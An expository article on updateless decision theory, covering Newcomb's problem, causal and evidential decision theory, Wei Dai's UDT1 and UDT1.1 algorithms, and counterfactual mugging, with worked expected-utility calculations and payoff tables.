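# Updateless decision theory: choosing a policy as a computation with many instances

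## Decisions that involve copies and predictors

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum. Under most theories of choice, an agent picks the act that looks best given everything she knows. Under UDT, she follows whichever complete plan for responding to evidence looked best before any evidence came in, regardless of what she has learned since. Unusually, UDT also treats the chooser as a computation, which can run in several places at once, including inside a machine built to predict it.

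This matters when there are copies of the agent, or when someone has predicted her choice and acted on the prediction. It matters little in ordinary decisions, such as buying a car. Philosophers had argued over such copy and prediction cases for forty years before Dai, mostly as a dispute between causal and evidential decision theory, and UDT is easiest to understand as a response to both.

Those two theories share their basic arithmetic. An agent has several options and does not know which state the world is in. Each option leads to an outcome in each state, and the outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an option is the average of these utilities, each weighted by the probability of its state, and a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. The theories differ in which probabilities they use as weights.

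### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case that shows the disagreement clearly, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record studied her and predicted her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left that box empty if it predicted two-boxing. She knows all this, and nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box.

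| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected utility conditional on her performing it, given what she now knows:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A & S)

The sum runs over the states S. P(S | A) is the probability of S given that she does A, and U(A & S) is the utility of doing A in that state. The formula gives the utility she would expect, on average, if she learned that she had just done A. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through the case of an agent who is 95% confident that the prediction is correct, treating utility as proportional to money. One-boxing has an expected utility of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and two-boxing has an expected utility of 0.05 × 1,001,000 +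 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000.

The predictor can also be much less reliable than that. The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, worked out how reliable it must be for EDT to favour one-boxing. With these sums, its reliability only has to exceed 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, given what the agent now knows. Among the several formulations in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the most compact is one that Lewis published in 1981:

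EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A & K)

Each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does now. The expected utility of an act A is the average of how well A would turn out under each hypothesis, weighted by the hypothesis's probability. That probability is the same whichever act she considers, which is the only difference from EDT. In Newcomb's problem only two hypotheses matter, that the million is there whatever she does and that it is absent whatever she does. If the first has probability p, one-boxing has an expected utility of 1,000,000p and two-boxing has 1,000,000p + 1,000, so two-boxing is better by 1,000 for every value of p.

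Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus on which choice is right. One-boxers point out that they leave with a million while two-boxers get a thousand, and that money was the only thing at stake. Two-boxers ask you to imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants you to do well. Whatever she saw, she would advise you to take both boxes, so they argue that you should do so without waiting for her advice. To the point that one-boxers end up richer, the textbook gives the standard reply that people in business class are richer than people in economy, but flying business class didn't make them rich. Likewise, the predictor gave the one-boxers better options, and they then passed up an extra thousand.

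According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists can grant that anyone who sees the problem coming would do well to train herself to one-box habitually, and still hold that one-boxing is irrational when she has to choose. On this view, it is rational to turn yourself into someone who will then act irrationally. Some people think this is a sound distinction between preparing for a problem and solving it. Others take it as a hint that CDT is evaluating the wrong thing, and UDT starts from this second view.

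### Two copies of one program

Copies of a program are common, though predictors can seem contrived. Suppose two identical deterministic programs run on separate machines with identical inputs, and each is designed to maximize only its own money. Each can take $1,000 or leave it, and whenever one leaves it, the other receives $1,000,000. They get $1,000,000 each if both leave the thousand and $1,000 each if both take it. If only one takes it, that one gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting (here, taking the thousand) whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Lewis used the same payoffs.

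A program that reasons by EDT leaves the thousand. Given that it does, its twin does too with probability 1, so leaving is worth 1,000,000 and taking is worth 1,000. A program that reasons by CDT starts from some probability q that its twin leaves the thousand. Leaving is then worth 1,000,000q and taking is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so it takes the thousand. Its twin reasons the same way, and each ends up with 1,000.

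The same code with the same input gives the same output, so one program never takes the thousand while the other leaves it. Yet for every value of q, the CDT calculation values at least one of the two acts at a sum that the act could not bring. At q = 0, for instance, it values leaving the thousand at zero, although any program that left it would receive a million.

Causal theorists know this and keep their view. Lewis would take the thousand no matter how certain he was that the other player would decide as he did. The other player's choice does not causally depend on his, so he would be a thousand better off either way. This reasoning holds the twin's choice fixed while varying the chooser's. For two runs of one program, that means supposing that the program gives different outputs on the same input, which is strange. But it is also strange to suppose that a fixed program returns something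 it does not in fact return, and UDT has to make sense of that supposition.

Lewis gave the prisoners Newcomb's payoffs because he thought the two puzzles were the same. On his account, the best way to predict someone is to build a replica of her, put it in a replica of her situation and watch what it does. The prisoner in the other cell is also a replica, though usually a rather poor one. A replica could even run on a computer or an abacus, as long as it matches her in the respects that bear on the decision. Neal denies that the puzzles are the same, though he, like Lewis, would defect against the other prisoner. UDT treats the puzzles as the same but gives the opposite answer to Lewis's.

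### Policies and the prior

Under both CDT and EDT, an agent chooses using the probabilities she holds at the moment of choice. For example, in a case with no predictor, a woman checks her barometer each morning and then decides whether to carry an umbrella. Out of a hundred mornings, 20 are rainy. The barometer reads low on 16 of the rainy mornings and 16 of the 80 dry ones. The nuisance of carrying the umbrella lowers her utility by 1 unit, and getting soaked without it lowers her utility by 4.

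Her prior is the set of probabilities she holds before taking any observation into account, and her prior probability of rain is 20%. The reading is low on 32 mornings, half of them rainy, so after a low reading she puts rain at 50%. This is her posterior, the probability conditional on what she has observed, and moving from prior to posterior is called updating. At 50%, she loses 2 on average by going without the umbrella and 1 by carrying it, so she carries it. After a high reading, the chance of rain is 4 in 68. She then loses about 0.24 on average by going without, so she leaves the umbrella at home.

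She could also have chosen a policy before seeing the reading. A policy is a complete mapping from possible observations to actions, so with two readings and two actions she has four options. Ex ante evaluation scores each policy by its expected utility under the prior. Over the hundred mornings, her loss is 100 if she always carries the umbrella, 80 if she never does, 132 if she carries it only on high readings, and 48 if she carries it only on low readings. Carrying it only on low readings is therefore the ex ante optimal policy, and it leads to the same actions as updating.

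The two methods agree here because a policy's score is the sum of one part for the low mornings and one for the high mornings, and what she does on each kind of morning affects only that part. She can therefore maximise each part separately, which amounts to updating and then choosing the best act. The methods can disagree when what she would do after one observation affects something else, such as what a predictor put in a box or what she receives when she observes something different.

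In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) pose the ex ante question for Newcomb's problem as what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, perhaps hypothetical, time. Their answer is one-boxing, which has the higher expected payoff even if the predictor is right only 75% of the time (750,000 against 251,000). They warn that the answer can depend on which earlier time is chosen. If the predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, a causal decision theorist who made her plans at any time after that would still plan to two-box, because her planning would come too late to affect the prediction. EDT favours one-boxing regardless of when the agent plans, because it scores policies by what they indicate about the prediction.

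So far EDT and ex ante evaluation agree. They come apart when the agent learns too much. The textbook sets a nice exercise on this: before you choose, the predictor threatens to show you what is in the opaque box unless you pay 100,000. An EDT agent pays. She knows that once she has seen the contents, her choice will no longer be evidence about them, and she will take both boxes whatever she sees. The predictor has very likely foreseen that, so she expects about 51,000 if she lets it open the box, against 850,000 if she pays up and then one-boxes. She spends a fortune to stay ignorant. (A CDT agent would pay nothing, but she was going to two-box anyway.)

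Under the prior, the policy "take only the opaque box, whatever it turns out to hold" has an expected value of $950,000 against a predictor that forecasts it with 95% accuracy, and the threat has no force against someone who follows it. The drawback is that, on the rare occasions when the predictor errs, the agent sees that the opaque box is empty, takes it anyway, and leaves a visible $1,000 behind. Counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment closely tied to UDT, raises the same problem in a much stronger form.

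### Which one am I?

Copies create a further difficulty that more facts about the world will not resolve. Suppose a machine makes an exact duplicate of a woman while she sleeps, and the two wake up in Room 1 and Room 2, which look the same from the inside. Both remember the same life and know the whole setup, including that the original is in Room 1, but neither can tell which room she is in.

Self-locating uncertainty is uncertainty about who, where or when one is, and it can remain even when one knows all the facts about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) likens it to having a complete map without the "you are here" arrow. In Lewis's example, one god throws manna from the tallest mountain and another throws thunderbolts from the coldest. Both know every fact about their world, but neither knows which god he is.

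The natural probability for the woman to give to Room 1 is one half, since nothing favours either room. Adlam, in *Questioning Self-Location*, doubts that rationality requires this. We can base the odds for a die on the symmetries of the physical process that makes it land on a face, but no such process put the woman into one of the two bodies.

The same puzzle arises in Newcomb's problem if the predictor simulates the agent in detail. The simulated agent also sees two boxes, so the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. Cooper and colleagues calculate the expected gain from one-boxing for an agent who gives each possibility a probability of one half. If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. If she is the real agent, one-boxing costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. This calculation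 is entirely causal, provided the simulation cares about what the real agent gets. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require such a simulation. He concludes that, if a simulated mind is conscious, CDT correctly recommends taking two boxes when the predictor relies on statistics and one box when it simulates the agent.

This defense depends on the probability of being the simulation, and people disagree about that number. Cooper and colleagues model the 75% predictor as one that tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent, and fills the box at random if it doesn't. One defensible way of counting then gives her a 1/4 probability of being in a simulation and another gives 1/3, which is the same dispute as in the Sleeping Beauty problem. The defense also doesn't help the two programs if each wants money for itself, because whichever program it is, taking the thousand still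 causes it to have a thousand more.

### Where UDT departs

UDT differs from both older theories in two ways. First, the agent evaluates policies from the prior, so she uses an observation only to find which part of her policy applies, not to reconsider which policy is best. Second, UDT treats the chooser as a computation rather than a body. Each place and time at which that computation runs is an instance of it, whether in the body in front of the boxes, in a copy, or in a predictor's simulation, and the agent makes one choice for all of them. The woman who woke up next door to her duplicate can therefore choose without working out which room she is in, by asking which action would be best for both occupants, given that both will take it.

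In updateless decision theory, an agent chooses what a computation returns, which determines both the prediction and the physical choice. In the simulation argument for CDT, an agent who might be a simulation can influence only one of them, depending on whether she is the simulation or the physical agent. Cooper and colleagues draw the same distinction for related proposals.

This makes no difference to the woman with the umbrella, because only one body runs her reasoning and the weather doesn't depend on what she would have done on some other morning. When a predictor responds to what she would do in other situations, her whole policy has consequences, including the parts she never carries out. If the predictor runs her reasoning to make its prediction, she is also choosing in that run.

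## Wei Dai's algorithm and its correction

An agent who chooses for all her instances at once has to work out what would follow from each possible result of her reasoning, in every place that reasoning runs. Dai's 2009 post gives an algorithm for doing this. Within a year he had found a flaw in it. In his corrected version, the agent chooses a whole policy rather than a single output.

In 1997, when he had no interest in AI, Dai was already writing about how people would deal with probabilities once minds could be copied. His *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) puts self-locating uncertainty near the top, well ahead of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, and also includes the question of what a decision is. He once supposed that nobody can change the quantum state of the universe, and that in deciding, you only choose which branch of it your consciousness continues into.

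Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had talked there about a "timeless decision theory" (TDT) without publishing it. Dai saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish it soon, so he combined ideas from the forum with some of his own in his 2009 post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*.

### Choosing what a program returns

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a bit string, X, containing all its memories and sensor data. It must output a string, Y, which is its decision. "Run S" doesn't answer how to choose Y, because the question is what S should be.

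Dai then asks what would follow if S, given X, returned Y instead of some other string Z. Any program that calls S as a subroutine with input X would receive Y. Someone who knows the rest of the program could then work out how receiving Y instead of Z changes its execution. Dai calls these effects the computational consequences of Y.

Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that simulates the agent, can be written as a short program of this kind. The first step calls S on a description of the two boxes and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if S returns "one box". The second step calls S again on the same description and pays out accordingly. The program pays $1,000,000 if S returns "one box" and $1,000 if S returns "two boxes". It never pays $1,001,000 or $0, because both steps call the same code on the same input.

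A predictor doesn't have to run S itself. It might run different code, S′, that always gives the same output as S, and the choice of Y still affects the prediction. The choice can also affect the prediction if S′ returns only the first bit of S's output, or agrees with S on only some inputs. Dai calls this wider class logical consequences. It covers a twin written in a different programming language, and a predictor who works out what an agent will do without simulating her.

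### The world programs and the final sum

Dai treats the physical universe as a program that runs S, the agent's decision algorithm, as a subroutine. The agent's preferences about the world then become preferences about how that program runs, though Dai left open how anyone could make this translation faithfully. The agent doesn't know which program her universe is, so the algorithm includes a list of candidates, P1, P2 and so on, called world programs. A complete run of P1 produces an execution history, E1, which records everything that happens in that run. The utility function U assigns a number to each combination of histories ⟨E1, E2, …⟩, with one history for each program on the list.

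The algorithm still needs a way to predict which histories would result from each possible output. It can't find out by running the world programs, because they call S, and S's output is what the algorithm has to determine. Dai therefore assumes a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that somehow assigns probabilities to the histories given each possible output.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, put the algorithm into a more careful notation. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the world programs would have the histories E = ⟨E1, E2, …⟩ if the algorithm returned Y on input X. For each pair of X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1. When UDT1 receives X, it computes for every possible output Y

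EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over all the combinations E, and it returns the Y with the highest value. Against the predictor from Newcomb's problem that is right 95% of the time, M would give a probability of 0.95 to histories with a full box if the output is "one box", and 0.05 if it is "two boxes", so the sums are the same as for EDT.

Dai regards even the maximization as provisional. Expected utility is the usual way to handle uncertainty about the world, but he uses it for uncertainty about mathematics only as a "temporary placeholder". He chose an exhaustive search through outputs for simplicity and expected a real system to use a cleverer method.

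The agent never updates in this procedure. She uses her observation X to identify which output she is choosing, but leaves the weights of the world programs unchanged. The woman with the barometer still makes the same choice as she would after updating. Treat each of her hundred mornings as a world program. On the mornings when the barometer reads high, nothing calls her algorithm with the input "low", so those mornings do not affect the comparison when she chooses an output for "low", and she carries the umbrella.

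Dai points out that the algorithm can safely ignore any program that never calls S with X and doesn't otherwise depend on what S returns for X, without setting that program's probability to zero and rescaling the rest. But a program that depends on S's output for X stays in the sum at its full weight, even if the agent can tell from X that she isn't in that world. Dai's first worked example, a program for counterfactual mugging, relies on this.

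### The mathematical intuition, and UDT's relatives

Nearly all the difficulty in UDT1 is in M, and Dai didn't say how M works. McAllister believes Dai generally assumed that M could read the full source code of the world programs, but notes that the formalism requires only enough information about them to assign probabilities. M also has to handle outputs that S will not return, so it needs a sensible way to suppose that a fixed program returns something else.

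UDT's relatives differ from it largely over how to make that supposition. Gary Drescher had already argued in *Good and Real* (2006) that an agent can reasonably act for the sake of things her act doesn't cause, such as the million in Newcomb's box. LessWrong's reference article *Updateless Decision Theory* says that Dai formulated UDT as something like a guess at what TDT would turn out to be, but TDT stayed closer to CDT. In TDT, the agent's computation is a point in a diagram of causes and effects, and the agent considers what changes when that point changes. She still updates on what she observes. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2017, keeps the diagrams and has the agent choose the output of her decision function. UDT is closer to EDT, and the LessWrong article describes UDT1 as EDT without the observations, because it conditions on the output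 but not on what the agent has seen. The article also quotes Soares as saying that Dai doesn't endorse FDT's use of causal diagrams and wants instead a method that, like EDT, conditions on a probability distribution, but one that also covers uncertainty about logic.

### Weights as belief and weights as caring

U takes a whole combination of histories at once, so the probabilities of the different worlds don't appear in the formula. They appear only in the special case where what the agent wants to happen in one world doesn't depend on what happens in any other. Dai observes that the agent's preferences then reduce to a probability distribution over the programs and a utility function for each one. In symbols, U is w1 × u1(E1) + w2 × u2(E2) + …, where w1 is the weight of the first program and u1(E1) is how good its history is.

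Only the product of a world's weight and its utilities affects what she does. If we halve a world's weight and double every utility in it, all her choices stay the same. The weights no longer add up to 1, but we can multiply them all by a constant to fix that without changing her choices. So although it's natural to read w1 as how likely the first world is to be the real one, it could equally be how much she cares about what happens in that world, and we couldn't tell which from her behaviour.

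For most agents, it matters little whether the weight they give a world is a belief or a measure of how much they care about it. It matters more for a UDT agent, because she keeps giving weight to worlds that her own observations have ruled out. If the weight is a belief, she seems to believe in a world she knows she isn't in, whereas if it measures caring, she just still cares about that world.

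Dai compared several interpretations of probability in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009). If probabilities are beliefs about which world one is in, there seems to be no reason to favour one world over another before any observation, yet the weights can't all be equal. If some worlds are more real than others, the choice of which ones are more real looks arbitrary. Another interpretation is that all possible worlds are real, and probabilities represent how much one cares about each. The later post *What Does Probability Really Mean* reports that many people on the forum prefer this last interpretation, though its author has reservations.

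There is a fairly obvious reason to let evidence constrain the weights. If a gambler's weights express her beliefs, and she thinks half of all throws of two dice come up double six, she is mistaken and will eventually learn so by losing money. If her weights express only how much she cares about each world, she cares unusually strongly about worlds full of double sixes, and it is hard to say what she has got wrong. The two readings are equivalent for calculating which choice to make, but that doesn't settle whether evidence can show the weights to be wrong.

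The special case also can't represent some preferences. Suppose an agent wants a poem to survive in at least one of two worlds. Survival in either world alone is worth 1 to her, and survival in both is also worth 1. A sum of separate terms would make survival in both worth 2, so no pair of weights can represent her preference. Dai's U can, because it assigns a value to both histories together.

Dai wanted this generality because of the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. Dai suggests that a general decision theory should treat this as its default setting, partly because nobody can rule it out. The agent would then have preferences over all of mathematics, and would "optimize" the parts of it that depend logically on her decisions and that she can reason about. That setting has no single actual world to have beliefs about,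 so it is easier to interpret the theory in terms of what the agent cares about than what she believes.

### Bayesian predictions from an urn

Dai's second worked example shows that an algorithm which never updates can still learn from experience. An urn holds 5 red balls and 5 white ones, and someone draws them one at a time without putting any back. Before each draw, the AI states a probability that the next ball will be red. If it states q, it scores log₂ q when the ball is red and log₂(1 − q) when the ball is white. The scores are never positive, and a confident wrong prediction gets a very negative score.

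Dai's world program takes a number n, from 1 to 10! (3,628,800), that fixes the order of the draws. Before every draw, the program calls S with the list of colours drawn so far. The AI's goal is to maximize the average score over all values of n.

Consider what S should return when the list contains a single red ball. Half of the orders, 1,814,400 of them, begin with red. In 806,400 of those the second ball is red too, and in the other 1,008,000 it is white. If S returns q on this input, its total score from the second draw in these orders is

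806,400 × log₂ q + 1,008,000 × log₂(1 − q)

An expression of this form is highest when q is the first number divided by the sum of the two, so the best output is 806,400 / 1,814,400, or 4/9. The orders that begin with white never call S with this list, so S's output here doesn't affect them.

After one red draw, the urn holds 4 red balls out of 9, so a Bayesian would give red a probability of 4/9. S arrives at the same number without discarding the orders that begin with white. By the same reasoning, the best output for every list is the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. In the run that Dai prints, the predictions are 0.5, then 0.444 after a red ball, 0.375 after a second red, and 0.429 after a white. By the last three draws the red balls have run out, and S predicts red with probability 0.

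That run, like every other, ends with a score of −7.977. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ten probabilities that S gave to the colours drawn, and their product is always 1/252 because there are 252 ways to arrange five red balls and five white ones. An AI that ignored the draws and assigned a probability of 0.5 every time would score −10.

Dai mentions a cruder way for S to find good predictions. S could generate random functions from lists of draws to predictions, compute the average score from following each one, and keep the best. This would work, but it differs slightly from the algorithm he had defined, because UDT1 chooses an output only for the one input it has received, while this search compares complete policies. The two are equivalent in the urn problem because the total score is a sum with one term for each list of draws, and each term depends only on the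 output for that list.

### Two numbered copies

Dai later explained how the error arose, and repeated the explanation in a comment on *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* (2024), the opening post of a series on turning UDT into a usable algorithm. When he worked through examples, he had often talked as if UDT1 found the best complete function from inputs to outputs, but the algorithm as written only picked the best output for the input it received. He had assumed that picking outputs this way would produce the best function, since UDT1 takes account of the logical relations between its instances. In February 2010 he published a case in which it apparently doesn't.

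A machine copies an agent, tells one copy that she is number 1, and tells the other that she is number 2. Each picks option A or option B without talking to the other. If they pick different options, each gets $10, and otherwise neither gets anything. With two possible inputs and two possible outputs, there are four policies:

| Policy | Number 1 picks | Number 2 picks | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
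| Always A | A | A | $0 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |
| A if number 1, B if number 2 | A | B | $10 |
| B if number 1, A if number 2 | B | A | $10 |

The table shows which policies win, but UDT1 chooses an output only for the input it receives, not a whole policy. When copy 1 considers returning A on the input "1", the value of A depends on what the same code returns on the input "2". If its mathematical intuition is that the two outputs would be the same, then A and B are both worth nothing, and it has no reason to prefer either.

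Suppose instead her intuition is that the outputs would differ. Then A and B are both worth $10, so she again has no reason to prefer either and breaks the tie by some rule, such as taking the first option in the alphabet. She picks A. Her twin goes through the same steps and also picks A. They both get nothing, and the intuition was false.

A human player would probably pick A as number 1 and B as number 2, since numbers and letters both come in a familiar order. Some of Dai's readers offered this as the solution. He replied that he knew the game was easy to win, but wanted to know whether an algorithm could find the winning move purely by considering the logical relations between its own instances.

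Other readers defended UDT1 by pointing out that its definition allows any mathematical intuition. The agent could have one that predicts number 1 will return A and number 2 will return B, and that holds the other copy's output fixed when each copy considers changing its own. Number 1 then calculates that A wins and B loses, number 2 calculates the reverse, and the predictions turn out to be correct. A critic called this cheating, because whoever wrote the intuition had already built the chosen policy into it. The defenders answered that Dai had never said where the intuition comes from, so one that works is enough to show that UDT1 can win.

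Both points are right. Some UDT1 agents do win the game, but that is because somebody solved it for them in advance, when the algorithm itself is supposed to solve it.

### UDT1.1

Dai's correction, UDT1.1, chooses the policy explicitly. Before reading its input, the algorithm considers every mapping from inputs to outputs that it could implement, computes what each would lead to in the world programs, and selects the best. It then reads the input and returns the output that the chosen mapping prescribes.

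In McAllister's notation, I is the set of mappings that the algorithm might be carrying out, for all it knows, and each member f of I assigns an output f(X) to every input X. The mathematical intuition now takes a mapping in place of an input and an output, so M(f, E) is the probability that the world programs would have the histories E if the algorithm carried out f. The algorithm computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

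for every f in I. It calls the mapping with the highest value f*, and on input X it returns f*(X). The calculation of f* doesn't involve X at all. As McAllister notes, an algorithm that remembers f* never needs to compute another expected utility, and from then on deciding is just a matter of looking things up.

In the game with numbered copies, UDT1.1 still faces a tie, because two of the four policies pay $10. The tie is harmless because both copies break it in the same way and so settle on the same policy, say "A if number 1, B if number 2". They then read their numbers and pick different options. If they were choosing outputs instead of a policy, breaking the tie identically would make them pick the same option and lose. If each tossed a coin, they would win only half the time.

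Dai claimed only that this fix is straightforward when every agent has the same source code and the same preferences. Agents with different code might list the policies in different orders and so choose different ones. If the labels were a spade and a club, they might not agree on which comes first. If their preferences also differ, they need a way to divide the gains. Dai had hoped that agents could reach good and fair outcomes by considering the logical relations between their decisions, but he concluded gloomily that these relations did not always seem enough to coordinate an agent with her own copy.

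An example from LessWrong shows that UDT1's problem doesn't depend on ties. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers her a choice of $10 or $20. He also simulates what she would have said if the coin had landed the other way, and he pays her nothing if the two answers differ. Asking for $20 whichever way the coin lands earns $20, always asking for $10 earns $10, and the two policies that give different answers earn nothing. UDT1.1 compares these policies and so always asks for $20.

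An agent using UDT1 can end up asking for $10. Suppose she sees heads, treats her answer on tails as independent of this one, and assigns probability q to asking for $10 on tails. Asking for $10 is worth 10q and asking for $20 is worth 20(1 − q), so she asks for $10 whenever q is above 2/3. If she reasons the same way on tails, she asks for $10 there too, which makes her expectation self-fulfilling.

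You could repair this case by giving UDT1 an intuition that her answers on heads and tails always match, so that she would see that $20 is worth more. But assuming that outputs match would not help the numbered copies, whose outputs need to differ, and assuming that they differ would make both answers worthless in the coin game. UDT1.1 needs neither assumption, because a policy already specifies the output for every input.

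### Selecting equilibria or reaching them

*UDT1.01 The Story So Far* explains the difference between UDT1 and UDT1.1 in terms of game theory. It treats the agent in each possible situation as a separate player, with all players sharing the same utility function. (If the agent updated, they wouldn't share one, because each would care only about her own branch of events.) A Nash equilibrium is a combination of moves in which no player could do better by changing her own move alone. Players who want the same thing can still be stuck in a bad equilibrium. In the coin game, asking for $10 on both sides is a bad equilibrium because changing either answer alone reduces the payment to zero. UDT1 chooses each player's move taking the others as given, while UDT1.1 chooses the best combination of moves for all the players in advance.

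On this account, UDT1.1 seems to be a method for selecting among equilibria. The best policy is always an equilibrium, because if one player could improve the result by changing her move, the policy with that change would have scored higher. Some contributors to LessWrong have argued that this description misses the point, and that UDT1.1 can reach equilibria that UDT1 can't. They base this on two small games in which two instances of one program play from separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons.

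In one game, both players get $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. The game has two equilibria, but UDT1 still chooses the better one. Both players have the same input, so UDT1 can prove that each player gets $200 if every instance with this input presses button 2.

In the other game, an experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the instructions may or may not be the same. Each player gets $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Obeying is better whatever the other player does, so there is only one equilibrium and the players don't have to select one. But suppose UDT1 has to prove what payoff an output would lead to before choosing that output. A player who hears "press button 1" can try to prove that if everyone who hears this obeys, each player gets $500. She can't, because the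 other player may have heard "press button 2", and her supposition doesn't cover that case. UDT1.1 considers the policy "press whichever button the experimenter names", and can prove that each player gets $500 under it.

Those who see UDT1.1 as selecting equilibria were not persuaded. They said that a player in the second game should obey unless she thinks that her obeying makes the other player less likely to obey. This is correct if the agent works with probabilities. If the other player obeys with probability r, independently of what she does, then obeying is worth 500r + 100(1 − r) and disobeying is worth 100r. Obeying is better by 100 + 300r, so UDT1 obeys.

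The two sides are describing different algorithms. If the mathematical intuition consists of proofs, UDT1 can't calculate a result that depends on what happens on another input, and UDT1.1 reaches outcomes that UDT1 can't. If the intuition consists of probabilities, UDT1 can always calculate an estimate, and how well it does depends on the probabilities it assigns to its own outputs on other inputs. Dai left the intuition unspecified, so his definitions don't settle which description is right.

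### The number of policies

The correction takes much more computation, because UDT1.1 compares one sum for each policy, while UDT1 compares one for each possible output. The number of policies is the number of outputs raised to the power of the number of inputs. With two outputs, two inputs give 4 policies and four inputs give 16. A predictor could attach a different payment to each of the 16.

The number of possible inputs grows quickly when an agent acts repeatedly, because her input is everything she has seen so far. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* estimates that an agent with |A| possible actions and |O| possible observations at each of n steps has about |A|^(|O|^n) policies. In the post's set-up, with two actions and two observations, there are 7 possible histories over three steps, and so 128 policies. Over five steps there are 31 histories and about 2.1 billion policies. Over ten steps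 there are 1,023 histories, and the number of policies has 308 digits.

The best policy can be easy to find even when there are many to choose from. The urn problem has infinitely many policies, because a prediction can be any number between 0 and 1, but the score splits into separate parts, so a few lines of arithmetic find the best one. If a predictor responds to the whole policy, though, the score may not split at all. According to the post, for any policy there is a possible environment that rewards an agent for following it exactly and punishes every departure. An algorithm that must do well in all such environments therefore has to consider every policy. The post's author thinks earlier research on UDT stalled at about this point, and that further progress requires assumptions about which environments the agent will face.

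## Why judge a choice from the prior

Searching through whole policies takes a lot of work, and in the urn and barometer examples it leads to the same choices as updating. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), posted on LessWrong a few months before Dai's algorithm appeared there, describes a case where the choices differ.

### Counterfactual mugging

Omega is a predictor that never lies. It tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided it predicted that she would hand over the $100 on tails. Nothing else depends on her answer.

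Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. The agent first hears of the game after the toss, so she had no chance to sign a contract that would fine her $1,000 for refusing. She will never meet Omega again, so paying can't earn her better treatment later. He also stipulates that if quantum mechanics produces many parallel worlds, the coin lands tails in nearly all of them, so few of her counterparts collect the prize. These conditions affect people's intuitions. LessWrong's page on the case reports Yudkowsky's argument that most people would pay if Omega were a regular part of their environment and often made such offers.

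Dai's program for the case, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, gives the agent a starting balance of $100. With the coin the way round that Nesov has it, the tails run calls her algorithm S on the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". The heads run never asks her for anything. It runs a predictor on S with the input "tails", and adds $10,000 if the predictor returns "give $100". The heads run therefore keeps its full weight of one half. If the predictor is perfect and utility equals money, the expected balances are

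Pay: ½ × 0 + ½ × 10,100 = $5,050

Refuse: ½ × 100 + ½ × 100 = $100

An agent who updates on tails drops the second term from each line, so she compares a balance of $0 with one of $100 and refuses to pay.

The predictor doesn't have to be very good. If it is right with probability r whichever policy she has, paying is worth 50 + 5,000r and refusing is worth 5,100 − 5,000r. The two are equal at r = 0.505, so 51% accuracy is enough. Dai's condition is that choosing to pay must raise the probability of the prediction "give $100" by a sufficient margin, which is one percentage point with these sums.

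Readers of Nesov's post objected that some other predictor might reward the opposite policy. They imagined a "No-mega", which asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying Omega gains $4,950(1 − p) on average and refusing gains $10,000p, so she should plan to refuse if p is above about 0.33. Others replied that she has no more reason to expect No-mega than a third predictor that rewards people for paying, and that these two roughly cancel. The reply seems right for an agent with an ordinary view of the world, but the objection shows that the best policy depends on what her prior contains, and UDT has no settled account of which prior to use.

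### Asking before and after the toss

If someone offers the agent a chance to commit herself in advance, what she commits to depends on when the offer comes. LessWrong's reference article on UDT assumes that Omega scans her at some point and later simulates the scan, so the offer could come at three different times.

| When she can commit | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Pay | Pay | Pay |
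| After the scan, before she learns the result of the toss | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| After she learns that it came up tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

Before the scan, a CDT agent commits to paying because her commitment will affect what the simulation does. After the scan, she can no longer influence the prediction. She assigns the same probability to receiving the $10,000 whether or not she commits, and committing costs her $100 half the time, for an average loss of $50, so she refuses. An EDT agent still commits at this point because her commitment is good evidence about the simulation. Once she knows that the coin came up tails, she can't win the prize whatever she chooses, so she also refuses.

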